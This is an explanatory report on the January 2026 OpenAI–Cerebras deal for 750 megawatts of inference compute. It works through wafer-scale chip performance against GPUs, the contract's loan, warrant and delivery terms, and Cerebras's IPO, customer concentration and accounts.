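# The OpenAI–Cerebras inference compute agreement of January 2026

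## What OpenAI bought, and why a wafer-sized chip answers faster

On 14 January 2026, OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras Systems announced a multi-year agreement under which OpenAI will run its models on 750 megawatts of Cerebras machines. The machines are for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Cerebras builds them around a chip about the size of a dinner plate, made from a whole silicon wafer that other chipmakers would cut into dozens of chips.

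OpenAI bought computing capacity to answer its users faster. OpenAI (2026) called the purchase "ultra low-latency AI compute", to come online in stages through 2028, and said that people who get answers in real time do more with the product and stay longer. Cerebras (2026) said that installation would begin in 2026, and that language models on its hardware respond up to 15 times faster than on systems built from graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that NVIDIA sells. Cerebras will also host the equipment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), so OpenAI is buying a running service rather than hardware. The companies already knew each other well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a personal investor in Cerebras, and the two companies considered a partnership as far back as 2017, according to court documents cited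 by The Decoder.

Neither company initially published a price. According to TechInformed, The Wall Street Journal first reported about $10 billion, and Reuters then reported more than $10 billion. Bloomberg's sources also put it above $10 billion. Cerebras's prospectus for its stock-market listing later gave a figure of more than $20 billion.

A megawatt of compute measures the electrical power that the equipment is built to draw, which doesn't determine the number of chips or their speed. *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 kilowatts for Cerebras's current processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3). Each CS-3, the computer that houses, powers and cools the processor, contains one WSE-3. At 23 kilowatts each, 750 megawatts would run about 32,600 CS-3s if all the power went to them. Cooling,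 networking and ordinary servers also need power, and neither company specified whether the 750 megawatts includes it. If they took a fifth of the total, the rest would run about 26,000 CS-3s.

The count also depends on which machine Cerebras installs. In August 2026 it introduced the CS-4, a rack with three faster wafers that draws about 125 to 135 kilowatts, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (*30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器*, 2026). At that draw, the same 750 megawatts would run about 17,000 to 18,000 wafers.

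### Why an answer waits on memory

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Both stages use the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, but they use them very differently. During prefill a chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens, so its capacity for arithmetic sets the pace. During decode for a single user the chip fetches a weight, applies it to one token and moves on to the next weight. The arithmetic is trivial and the fetching is not. As He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *WaferLLM*, point out, a GPU typically has only about 100 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, while the weights of a model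 run to tens of gigabytes. They sit in separate memory beside the processor and have to cross over again for every token. The speed of that crossing is the memory bandwidth, and it puts a ceiling on decode:

tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If those weights take up 70 gigabytes, a chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory for each token it generates for a single user. NVIDIA's B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so one B200 can generate at most about 114 tokens a second for that user, even if it could do the arithmetic faster.

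The WSE-3 keeps its weights in SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor and spread among the cores that use it. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its total bandwidth as 21 petabytes a second, more than 2,600 times that of the B200. Dividing that bandwidth by the size of the weights, as before, gives a ceiling of 300,000 tokens a second. No one has come near that speed, because reading the weights would take only 3.3 microseconds per token, and at that scale the limit comes from delays that hardly matter on a GPU, such as the time a message needs to cross the wafer.

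Comparing one wafer with one GPU overstates the wafer's advantage, though, because nobody serves a large model from a single GPU. Operators split the weights over several GPUs, which read their shares at the same time. *MLSYSIM* (2026) calculates that five of NVIDIA's older H100s, each reading 3.35 terabytes a second, would take 21.5 milliseconds per token to run a model with 360 gigabytes of weights, or about 47 tokens a second. Eight B200s would raise the ceiling for the 70-gigabyte model from 114 to about 900 tokens a second. But the GPUs must also exchange partial results at every layer, and He and colleagues doubt that large groups of them can keep this traffic from cancelling out the gain.

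Batching changes the comparison more. If a hundred users are waiting, the GPU can read each weight once and apply it to all hundred tokens. Each user still gets at most 114 tokens a second, but the chip's total output can approach 11,400 if it has enough arithmetic capacity and enough memory for all the conversations. This is how GPU services become cheap. Speed per user and total output are therefore separate measures, and a machine can be far ahead on one but only slightly ahead on the other.

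Many recent large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides some layers into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. If a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each but uses only 50 billion per token, the machine reads 50 gigabytes per token instead of 1,000, and the ceiling on speed rises twentyfold on any hardware. This helps the GPU most, because memory reads limit its speed. Batching helps less with these models, because different users' tokens go to different experts. The system must still hold all trillion parameters in memory, and the wafer is short of memory.

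### Forty-four gigabytes per wafer

The WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. SRAM takes far more silicon per bit than the memory stacked beside a GPU, so the WSE-3 has about a quarter of a B200's memory despite being dozens of times larger. Even the 70-gigabyte model in the example needs two wafers. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter needs at least 23, not counting space for the key-value cache, the model's running record of each conversation. Six B200s would hold the same weights. At 23 kilowatts a wafer, one copy of the model draws over half a megawatt, so 750 megawatts would power about 1,400 copies.

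Cerebras can run a model too large for its SRAM by streaming the weights in from an external store, but this is too slow for fast answers. *MLSYSIM* assumes that the store delivers 1.2 terabytes a second, which is a guess because Cerebras has published no figure. At that rate, its 360-gigabyte model needs 300 milliseconds per token for one user, 14 times longer than on the five H100s. For OpenAI's models, Cerebras therefore keeps all the weights in SRAM and arranges the wafers in a pipeline, as Er (2026) describes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. The first wafer holds the model's first layers and passes its result to the second wafer, which holds the next layers, and so on.

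The handover between machines is the weak point, because data moves far more slowly between CS-3s than inside them. ServeTheHome lists 150 gigabytes a second for data entering and leaving a CS-3, with a delay of 5 microseconds, and 21.6 petabytes a second inside it, which is 144,000 times as fast. The slow link is a fairly small problem in decode, where only one list of numbers per token passes between two layers. For a large model that list is perhaps 16 kilobytes, which takes about a tenth of a microsecond to transfer, on top of the delay. Prefill puts more load on the link. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would send 10,000 such lists, and each crossing would take about a millisecond.

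The link between wafers does rule out splitting a layer across them. GPU operators commonly spread the experts of one layer over many chips, so every token travels to its experts and back at each layer. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, concluded that delay and limited bandwidth between wafers prevent this even on the newer CS-4, and that pipelining is "the only viable solution".

In a pipeline, the total delay grows with the number of wafers. Twenty-three crossings at 5 microseconds each add up to 115 microseconds per token, which would still allow about 8,700 tokens a second. The delays limit speed more in much larger models. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as delivering more than 1,000 tokens a second on models exceeding 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model fills 228 wafers. With the CS-3's 5 microseconds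 per crossing, the delays alone would limit it to about 880 tokens a second. The CS-4 cuts each crossing to 2 microseconds, which raises the limit to about 2,200. The advertised speed is therefore at least arithmetically possible, on a machine of 76 racks drawing around 10 megawatts.

In a pipeline, one user's token occupies one wafer at a time, so the other 22 sit idle unless they are processing other users' tokens. The hardware is fast for each user but economical only when many people use it at once.

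### Fifteen times faster than what?

Cerebras did not name the model or the GPU behind its January claim of "up to 15×". In a footnote, it attributes its comparisons to third-party benchmarks or internal testing and warns that results vary with the workload and the model. The claim therefore can't be checked as stated, only compared with other people's measurements.

The most detailed of these come from He and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, who wrote their own inference software for the previous wafer, the WSE-2. They compared the wafer with one NVIDIA A100, a GPU from the same generation of manufacturing technology, running the widely used program vLLM. With prompts and answers of 4,096 tokens each, the wafer produced 2,480 tokens a second on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the GPU produced 78. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama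 2, the wafer produced 1,848 and the GPU 48. The wafer was 31.6 and 38.6 times as fast, well above Cerebras's own figure of 15. But the test compared a whole wafer with a single GPU, and the wafer produced only 1.4 and 1.7 times as many tokens per unit of energy.

These results also show that little of the wafer's memory bandwidth becomes output speed. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 8B's weights take up 16 gigabytes. An A100 reads 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second depending on the version, so its bandwidth limits it to around 100 to 125 tokens a second, and it reached 78. The WSE-2 reads 22 petabytes a second, enough for about 1.4 million tokens a second, but it reached less than 0.2 percent of that.

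On the basic operation of decode, multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, He and colleagues measured a 606-fold advantage over the A100, where bandwidth alone would predict 7,000-fold. They attribute the gap to cores that cannot fully overlap fetching with computing, underused cores at the edge of the wafer, and the time messages take to travel between distant cores. Using more of the wafer can even slow decode. The 8-billion-parameter model ran at 2,700 tokens a second on a grid of 420 by 420 cores, but at 2,243 on 660 by 660. The advantage shrinks further in a full model because each core has only 48 kilobytes of memory. The software must therefore pipeline layers within the wafer as well, which leaves idle gaps that cut its use of the chip fivefold. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit, so the team ran some of its layers and extrapolated a speed of 840 tokens a second.

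Hu and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory measured the WSE-3 itself, again against A100 GPUs. The GPUs were consistently faster in prefill. A snapshot of the wafer at work showed only a small fraction of its cores more than 90 percent busy, because a language model's matrices do not divide evenly among 900,000 cores. In decode the wafer was much faster, and its lead grew with the length of the conversation. GPU delays rose from tens to hundreds of milliseconds per step, while the wafer's stayed in the tens of microseconds. Taken literally, that would mean tens of thousands of tokens a second, several times more than Cerebras advertises for any model, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

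Both teams used the A100, which dates from 2020. A B200 reads memory four to five times as fast. If decode speed rises in proportion, the gap that He and colleagues found would narrow to between 6 and 10 times, though using a WSE-3 instead of the WSE-2 would widen it again. A 15-fold speedup per user is believable against one modern GPU but probably too high against a group of GPUs tuned for speed.

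OpenAI's own speeds for the same model provide another check. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service. That implies about 54 tokens a second for Standard, but Standard is a price tier, and GPUs can run faster. OpenAI also sells a Fast mode, which runs at up to 2.5 times the speed of Standard, according to *Fast mode for API Customers*. At those maximums, the Cerebras version is 5.6 times as fast as Fast mode.

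Er reports tests that Cerebras ran itself. Sol on Cerebras produced output 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and 5 times faster than the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The rivals' speeds came from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Sol also finished the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, in 11 hours, while Fable 5 took 78 hours. Because the models differ, both comparisons reflect their size and design as well as the chips.

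Cerebras's most informative test ran Sol on both sides of the comparison, using a set of office tasks called GDPval. The whole job finished 5.6 times as fast. If token generation was 14 times as fast, about 12 percent of the original time went to things the wafer does not speed up, such as running tools and waiting for them. An agent that spends half its time on tools would finish less than twice as fast, however quickly the wafer generated tokens.

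### The OpenAI models that run on Cerebras

Before January, the two companies had worked together to get OpenAI's gpt-oss models running well on Cerebras hardware (Sen, 2026, *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Systems To Power OpenAI*). Anyone can download these open-weight models, and OpenAI also supported them on NVIDIA and AMD chips. Cerebras now showcases one of them, gpt-oss-120B, quoting more than 4,400 tokens a second per user on the CS-4, according to 快科技.

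On 12 February 2026, four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released the first product under the new agreement. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on the WSE-3. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, called it OpenAI's first production model on non-NVIDIA hardware and wrote that it was reportedly about 15 times as fast as its predecessor. That matches the number in Cerebras's January statement, but Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex (Neowin, *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*), and a smaller model is faster on any chip. OpenAI offered it as a research preview, at first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

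In August, OpenAI brought this speed to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, so customers no longer had to accept a weaker model to get faster answers. But few customers could use it, because OpenAI opened the Ultrafast tier as a limited preview for selected business customers, including the trading firm Jane Street. It promised wider access "as capacity grows". On its sign-up page for Ultrafast updates, OpenAI asked applicants to describe their workload and said it would choose among them by fit and availability. OpenAI published no price for the preview. For comparison, Appwrite, a software company, lists Sol at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written on Standard, and double that in Fast mode.

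OpenAI's next Ultrafast model, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the B200, rather than on Cerebras chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, announced its release on 1 October 2026 at up to 8 times the speed of Astra's Standard mode. OpenAI made it available immediately through its API and to eligible users of ChatGPT Work and Codex. Harris gives no figure in tokens per second, and Astra's 8 and Sol's 14 are multiples of different baselines, so the two speeds can't be compared directly. But reaching up to 8 times Standard speed on GPUs confirms that much of the gap between Standard and Ultrafast comes from how OpenAI chooses to run its chips.

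## The contract's terms and delivery through 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI and Cerebras signed the Master Relationship Agreement (MRA), the contract behind the January announcement. Cerebras (2026) disclosed most of the contract's known terms in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 13 May 2026.

Under the MRA, Cerebras must deliver 750 megawatts of capacity and OpenAI must buy it. Cerebras will deliver it from 2026 through 2028 in tranches, each with its own due date. That averages 250 megawatts a year, and Cerebras refers to an "initial 250 MW" made up of several tranches. Each tranche has a term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to five, so capacity that arrives at the end of 2028 could still be serving OpenAI in 2033. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts for deployment by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. The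 companies would still have to agree on delivery dates for this additional capacity.

OpenAI's commitment is take-or-pay, meaning it must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, but it starts paying only when a tranche arrives. OpenAI therefore bears the loss if customers turn out not to want faster answers, while late data centres would delay payment to Cerebras. OpenAI also reimburses Cerebras for certain data-centre costs and has some choice over how it takes the capacity. Cerebras expects mostly cloud revenue from the contract but warns that OpenAI's choices could shift the mix towards hardware, so OpenAI may end up owning some of the machines.

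The contract limits which buildings Cerebras can rent. Cerebras must spread the tranches over a specified number of data centres, each campus must reach a minimum size, and the sites must meet physical security and cybersecurity requirements.

The two companies have also agreed to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware together. This could make the models run much faster, because a developer who knows the chip in advance can choose matrix dimensions that divide evenly among its cores.

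An exclusivity clause bars Cerebras from supporting, collaborating with or selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of OpenAI. Cerebras doesn't name them when describing the clause, but it warns investors that such restrictions may keep it from working with leading AI companies and from finding other large customers. Cerebras still made a deal with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in March 2026.

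### Ten billion dollars or twenty?

The prospectus lists a price of more than $20 billion, twice the "more than $10 billion" in the January press reports. Cerebras (2026) repeated the higher figure in its first-quarter results on 23 June. The Information reported that OpenAI's commitment had grown between January and April.

The evidence in the prospectus suggests instead that the first reports were too low. Both the reports and the prospectus give the capacity as 750 megawatts, and Cerebras ties the $20 billion to the deal it announced in January, without mentioning a later enlargement. The option on 1.25 gigawatts doesn't explain the difference either, because the warrant that Cerebras issued to OpenAI in December 2025 already provided for a total of 2 gigawatts. A note in Cerebras's accounts on important events between the end of 2025 and 31 March 2026 lists OpenAI's loan, a sale of shares,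 a Canadian data-centre lease and the AWS deal, but no change to the MRA. A $10 billion addition to the company's largest contract would have belonged on that list. The companies could still have changed the price in April, after the note's cut-off date, but "more than $10 billion" was always compatible with $20 billion, and anonymous sources often give a safe lower bound.

OpenAI would pay $13.3 million per megawatt at $10 billion, and pays $26.7 million at $20 billion. Both figures cover the whole period of service, which is three or four years depending on the tranche. The $26.7 million works out at $8.9 million a year if every tranche runs for three years and $6.7 million if every tranche runs for four. Cerebras has not published how the tranches are split between the two terms. Comparing the $26.7 million with another supplier's annual rent would overstate Cerebras's relative price by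 a factor of three to four.

The full 750 megawatts would take about 32,600 CS-3s, so OpenAI would pay around $610,000 per machine over the term, or $150,000 to $205,000 a year. These are minimum figures, since Cerebras says the contract is worth "more than" $20 billion. It's unclear whether that total includes the reimbursed data-centre costs.

### A customer that lends to its supplier

In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest to speed up engineering, manufacturing and data-centre construction. Cerebras must repay the loan in equal instalments over three years, starting once it has delivered the last tranche of the initial 250 megawatts, and no later than 31 December 2032. It can repay early without penalty.

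Cerebras can repay the loan in cash or by supplying computing capacity, hardware or other services. OpenAI waives the interest on any portion not repaid in cash, so that portion works like an interest-free advance payment for computing.

The balance sheet suggests that Cerebras may repay the loan quickly. At the end of June, Cerebras (2026) carried the loan at $918 million and classed $736 million, about 80 percent, as current, meaning due within a year. With equal instalments over three years, only about a third would be current. Cerebras could repay faster than the instalments require by supplying computing, but companies also class a debt as current when the lender can demand the money back.

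If the MRA ends for any reason other than a serious breach that OpenAI fails to fix, or if certain other trigger events occur, Cerebras may have to repay the remaining principal and interest on the loan immediately. OpenAI can also tell the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions about the loan money, and decide for itself what happens to it. Cerebras could therefore lose its largest contract and owe up to $1 billion at the same time. That could have put Cerebras out of business before its listing, but it could pay now, since it had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

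### A warrant worth billions

Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price once OpenAI meets stated conditions. The warrant covers 33,445,026 non-voting shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total.

| Shares | Condition for vesting | Value at $185 | Value at $97.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,459,337 | Cerebras receives the loan (January 2026) | $825 million | $436 million |
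| 5,574,171 | Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain fee payments | $1,031 million | $545 million |
| 23,411,518 | Capacity reaches its committed delivery dates, in stages up to 2 gigawatts | $4,331 million | $2,288 million |
| 33,445,026 | All of the above | $6,187 million | $3,269 million |

The first price is from Cerebras's initial public offering (IPO) in May, and the second is the closing price on 12 November 2026. OpenAI gets the full number of shares only if it takes up the whole option and buys 2 gigawatts. The warrant expires on 24 December 2035 or shortly after OpenAI has no purchase commitments or payments left under the MRA, whichever comes first.

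For the $40 billion test, Cerebras multiplies its share count by the average share price over 30 days, weighted by trading volume. With roughly 223 million shares after the IPO, the average has to exceed about $180, slightly less than the IPO price. The shares closed at $227.34 on 23 June, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which would value Cerebras at about $50 billion. OpenAI may well have earned this part during the summer, though one day's close doesn't establish a 30-day average. If it did, the later fall to $97.75, which values Cerebras at about $22 billion, would not take it away, because the condition depends on the first date the value passes the threshold. If the average never got high enough, OpenAI can still earn this part through its fees.

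The warrant can be seen as a volume discount, because 70 percent of the shares vest only as OpenAI buys more capacity. If the optional 1.25 gigawatts cost as much per megawatt as the first 750, the full 2 gigawatts would cost about $53 billion, and the warrant would be worth 6 percent of that at November's price or 12 percent at the IPO price. If OpenAI stops at 750 megawatts and the capacity-linked shares vest in proportion to megawatts, which Cerebras doesn't specify, OpenAI would receive about 18.8 million shares. At $97.75 each, they would be worth $1.8 billion, or 9 percent of a $20 billion bill.

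Those are ordinary discounts for a very large order, but Cerebras probably expected to give away much less. In December 2025, the month it issued the warrant, it bought back shares from employees at $36.23 each, which would make the entire warrant worth $1.2 billion. The discount has grown because the share price rose, and investors who bought at the IPO share its cost through dilution.

Critics of AI financing would call this a circular deal, in which money and shares pass between a supplier and its customer until it's hard to tell how much real demand lies behind the sales. Some of the terms support that view. OpenAI lends to Cerebras, which uses the money to build what OpenAI will rent. For making the loan, OpenAI earned shares worth $436 million in November, over 40 percent of what it lent, on top of the interest. OpenAI's order also makes Cerebras more valuable, which helps to meet the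 $40 billion condition for OpenAI to earn more shares. OpenAI can require Cerebras to register the shares for resale, and could then sell them to the public and use the proceeds to pay Cerebras. Sam Altman's personal investment in Cerebras adds to the suspicion, although Cerebras says it believes the terms are comparable to those that unrelated parties would reach.

The discount reading explains more of the deal than the circular one. In the most worrying kind of circular deal, a supplier gives a customer the cash to buy its products, so some of the sales exist only because the seller paid for them. Cerebras gave OpenAI no cash. OpenAI owes fees for every tranche that arrives, and even at the IPO price the whole warrant is worth less than a third of the $20 billion, so OpenAI must get most of the money elsewhere. The circular reading fits best for the 30 percent of the shares that OpenAI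 can earn without any new capacity arriving. The loan and the warrant do concentrate risk, because Cerebras can lose its orders and its credit together if it fails to deliver.

### What happens when a tranche is late

Cerebras owes OpenAI service credits, which reduce OpenAI's monthly fees, when capacity is late or the service falls short. Credits for late capacity began to accrue on 1 October 2026, subject to adjustment for delays the contract excuses. Cerebras has 30 days to fix a failure. After 90 days, either company can cancel the tranche. Cerebras presumably wanted this right too because it could otherwise keep owing credits for a site that may never open.

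Cerebras estimates that less than 5 percent of OpenAI's commitment could be cancelled in 2026. That is at most 37.5 megawatts, or about $1 billion of a $20 billion contract. If the 90 days run from the start of October, they end on 30 December, so only tranches already late at the start of October could be cancelled in 2026. This timing helps keep the estimate low and makes it a poor guide to 2027, when much more capacity falls due.

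OpenAI can also terminate part or all of the MRA if Cerebras misses its delivery dates or its service falls far enough below the agreed standard. Full termination would end the purchases and could make the loan due immediately. OpenAI would have reasons to hesitate, because it would lose capacity it has promised to customers and the unvested part of its warrant would become worthless.

Much of the risk lies with companies Cerebras doesn't control. It rents its data centres, and warns that a landlord's delay in opening one may not excuse its own late delivery to OpenAI. Any penalty the landlord pays may also be smaller than what Cerebras owes. Cerebras has already had disputes with data-centre providers, and says many developers lack experience with parts of the work.

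### Finding buildings with power

By August 2026, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. It did not say how much was live. Cerebras still needs at least 150 megawatts more for OpenAI by the end of 2028, and probably much more, because the 600 megawatts also have to serve its other cloud customers, such as the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable. It described its further prospects as "gigawatts", but none of that capacity is under contract.

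Cerebras appears to have more trouble finding powered sites than making machines. It planned to raise its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, with new production lines at the contract manufacturers Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, and it said it had secured the wafers it needs from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Its machines also don't use several parts that are in short supply, including the stacked memory that GPUs depend on. But they need buildings with a large power connection, liquid cooling and fast networks, and Cerebras often has to spend a long time refitting buildings first. It currently rents its data centres, though it may build its own.

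Cerebras's leases can last longer than OpenAI's commitments. In March 2026 Cerebras signed a lease in Canada with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion over ten years, or $220 million a year. An OpenAI tranche lasts three or four years, or five at most. If Cerebras fills that building for OpenAI and OpenAI leaves as soon as it can, Cerebras will have to cover six or seven more years of rent by serving other customers on ageing machines. The landlord bought $15 million of Cerebras shares when it signed the lease.

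Some capacity reached OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Codex-Spark was running on Cerebras in February. Cerebras also reported revenue from reimbursed data-centre costs of $4.1 million in the first quarter and $14.5 million in the second, so the data-centre space in use was growing fast from a low base.

The accounts also allow a rough estimate of how low OpenAI's capacity was. In the second quarter, Cerebras earned $127.7 million from cloud and other services, excluding reimbursed costs and the accounting effect of customer warrants. At the MRA's price of $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, that revenue would pay for about 57 to 77 megawatts. Some of it came from other customers, so OpenAI's average capacity in the quarter was probably lower, and in any case at most about a tenth of the 750 megawatts.

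Cerebras's forecast for the rest of 2026 suggests that the first 250 megawatts were running behind an even schedule. In August the company expected revenue of $880 million to $890 million for the year on the same adjusted basis, which left $263 million to $275 million for the fourth quarter, including hardware sales. OpenAI alone would owe $417 million to $556 million for a full quarter of 250 megawatts. So even before the credits began to accrue in October, Cerebras was not counting on having all 250 megawatts in service for most of the fourth quarter. A large delivery in the last weeks of December would still fit the forecast, because it would add almost nothing to the year's revenue.

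## Cerebras's stock-market listing and its dependence on a few customers

Cerebras's shareholders worry about late delivery because the OpenAI contract accounted for most of the company's value when it went public in May 2026. Cerebras had abandoned an earlier attempt to list, made before it had the contract.

Cerebras first filed for an IPO in September 2024. Its main customer then was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that provided 85 percent of its revenue that year and had agreed to buy a stake in the company. The planned stake led to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for national security risks. US officials had worried that G42's ties to Chinese companies could give China access to American technology. The review delayed the listing. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025, but Cerebras still did not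 go public, and it withdrew the filing in October 2025.

According to Sacra's research note *OpenAI's side chip*, Cerebras withdrew amid regulatory scrutiny and concern about how much of its revenue came from G42. The scrutiny can't fully explain the withdrawal, since the review had ended six months earlier. Cerebras also had less need to raise money on the stock market by then, because private investors had invested more in September at a valuation of $8.1 billion.

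In December Cerebras signed the MRA with OpenAI. Two months later it raised another $1 billion in a private round led by the investment firm Tiger Global that valued it at $23 billion, according to Sacra. It filed for an IPO again in April 2026, and on 13 May it sold 30 million shares at $185 each. The underwriters bought another 4.5 million, bringing the total raised to about $6.4 billion before fees. Cerebras called it the largest semiconductor IPO ever. The share price valued the company at about $41 billion, five times the September figure. The new shareholders got almost no say in running the company, because the existing owners' shares carried 20 votes each and about 99 percent of the total voting power.

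The OpenAI contract changed what Cerebras could promise these investors. In 2025, 70 percent of its revenue came from selling hardware, which requires a new order for every sale. In 2026 it could show $24.6 billion of contracted future revenue, 48 times its 2025 sales, mostly from renting out computing capacity. Its largest future customer was now an American AI company rather than a Gulf group whose orders can require US export licences. However, a week after the new filing became public, TechInsights judged in *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) that Cerebras had not addressed the risks of customer concentration and geopolitics.

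### Two customers become three

Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* noted that two customers provided about 86 percent of Cerebras's 2025 revenue, but predicted that the OpenAI and AWS deals would diversify it. Later figures only partly support that prediction.

| Share of revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85% | 24% | 7% |
| MBZUAI | not given separately | 62% | 38% |
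| OpenAI | none | none | 34% |
| All other customers | 15% | 14% | 21% |

MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but Cerebras classes G42 and MBZUAI as related parties with respect to each other. Under US accounting rules, two organisations are related if one controls or can significantly influence the other, or if a third party has that power over both. Investors therefore have reason to count them as one source of demand. Together they provided at least 85 percent of revenue in 2024 and 86 percent in 2025, so Cerebras's dependence on its largest source of demand had not eased.

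In the third quarter of 2026, the Abu Dhabi customers' share of Cerebras's revenue fell to 45 percent, mainly because OpenAI became a customer and spent about $72 million. The Abu Dhabi customers' combined spending fell only 13 percent. MBZUAI spent about $80 million, almost exactly its quarterly average for 2025, while G42's spending halved from about $31 million to $15 million.

The better evidence of diversification is the spending by customers outside the big three, shown in the bottom row. They spent about $44 million in the quarter, two and a half times their 2025 average. The growth came from many buyers, including the software companies Block and Figma and the drugmaker GSK. But these customers still account for only a fifth of revenue, and OpenAI has hardly begun to pay. At the MRA's price, OpenAI's $72 million for the quarter would rent roughly 32 to 43 megawatts, about a twentieth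 of what it has ordered. As Cerebras delivers the rest, OpenAI's share of revenue will rise well above 34 percent unless spending by the other customers grows just as fast.

Cerebras has also relied on its large customers for financing. G42 and MBZUAI paid substantial sums in advance for their machines, and OpenAI later provided a loan. In January and April 2026, G42 exercised two warrants to buy a total of 3.5 million shares at one cent each, a stake worth about $650 million at the IPO price.

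### A backlog that runs into the 2030s

At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion in remaining performance obligations, often called backlog, which is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Cerebras expected to earn it over many years.

| Period | Share of backlog | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 and 2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion |
| 2028 and 2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion |
| 2030 and later | 42% | $10.3 billion |

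OpenAI's payments continue well past the 2028 delivery deadline because each tranche's term starts only when that tranche arrives. Even without extensions, capacity that starts in December 2028 would earn Cerebras fees until late 2031 or 2032.

The schedule also allows a rough inference about the contract's undisclosed terms. If Cerebras delivered 250 megawatts in the middle of each year and every tranche ran for three years, 22 percent of OpenAI's payments would fall in 2026 and 2027, 56 percent in 2028 and 2029, and 22 percent later. With four-year terms, the split would be about 17, 46 and 37 percent, which is much closer to the actual schedule. Cerebras therefore probably expected mostly four-year terms, or deliveries weighted towards 2028. The comparison is slightly inexact because the backlog includes other customers' orders.

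The backlog was $25.4 billion on 30 June 2026, according to Cerebras's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its second-quarter results. OpenAI accounts for about four-fifths of it, because its contract is worth more than $20 billion and it has made few payments so far. The backlog rose by only $0.8 billion in six months. Cerebras earned $374 million of revenue in that time, so new orders added at most about $1.2 billion, even if all of that revenue came out of the backlog. Companies usually report lease income separately, so the backlog may not include some of the AWS business.

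In August Cerebras also said it planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027. It now expects $940 million to $960 million for 2026. Tripling that would bring in about $2.85 billion in 2027, for a two-year total of $3.8 billion, close to the $3.7 billion scheduled for those years in its backlog. Cerebras could therefore roughly meet its target with orders it already had at the end of 2025, if it finishes the data centres on time.

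### Reading the accounts

Cerebras's revenue rose 76 percent in 2025 to $510.0 million, and it reported net income of $237.8 million. The profit came from a $363.3 million accounting gain tied to an earlier promise to sell shares at a price agreed in advance. Accounting rules treat such a promise as a debt that grows when the shares gain value. Cerebras recorded a $401.3 million loss on this debt in 2024, then the gain when the obligation ended in 2025. Excluding the gain and the $49.8 million expense of paying staff in shares, Cerebras lost $75.7 million in 2025, more than three times the equivalent loss of $21.8 million in 2024.

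The IPO distorted the 2026 accounts in the other direction. Many employees held share awards that took effect only once the company listed, so Cerebras had to record years of accumulated share pay in the second quarter. It lost $450.5 million that quarter, of which about $377 million was share pay.

Cerebras prefers to be judged on core revenue, its own adjusted measure. For the third quarter, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $210.8 million under standard US accounting rules (GAAP), while Cerebras's core figure was $230.9 million. Two adjustments connect them:

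| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | $210.8 million |
| Add the accounting cost of customer warrants | + $36.4 million |
| Subtract data-centre costs passed on to customers | − $16.3 million |
| Core revenue | $230.9 million |

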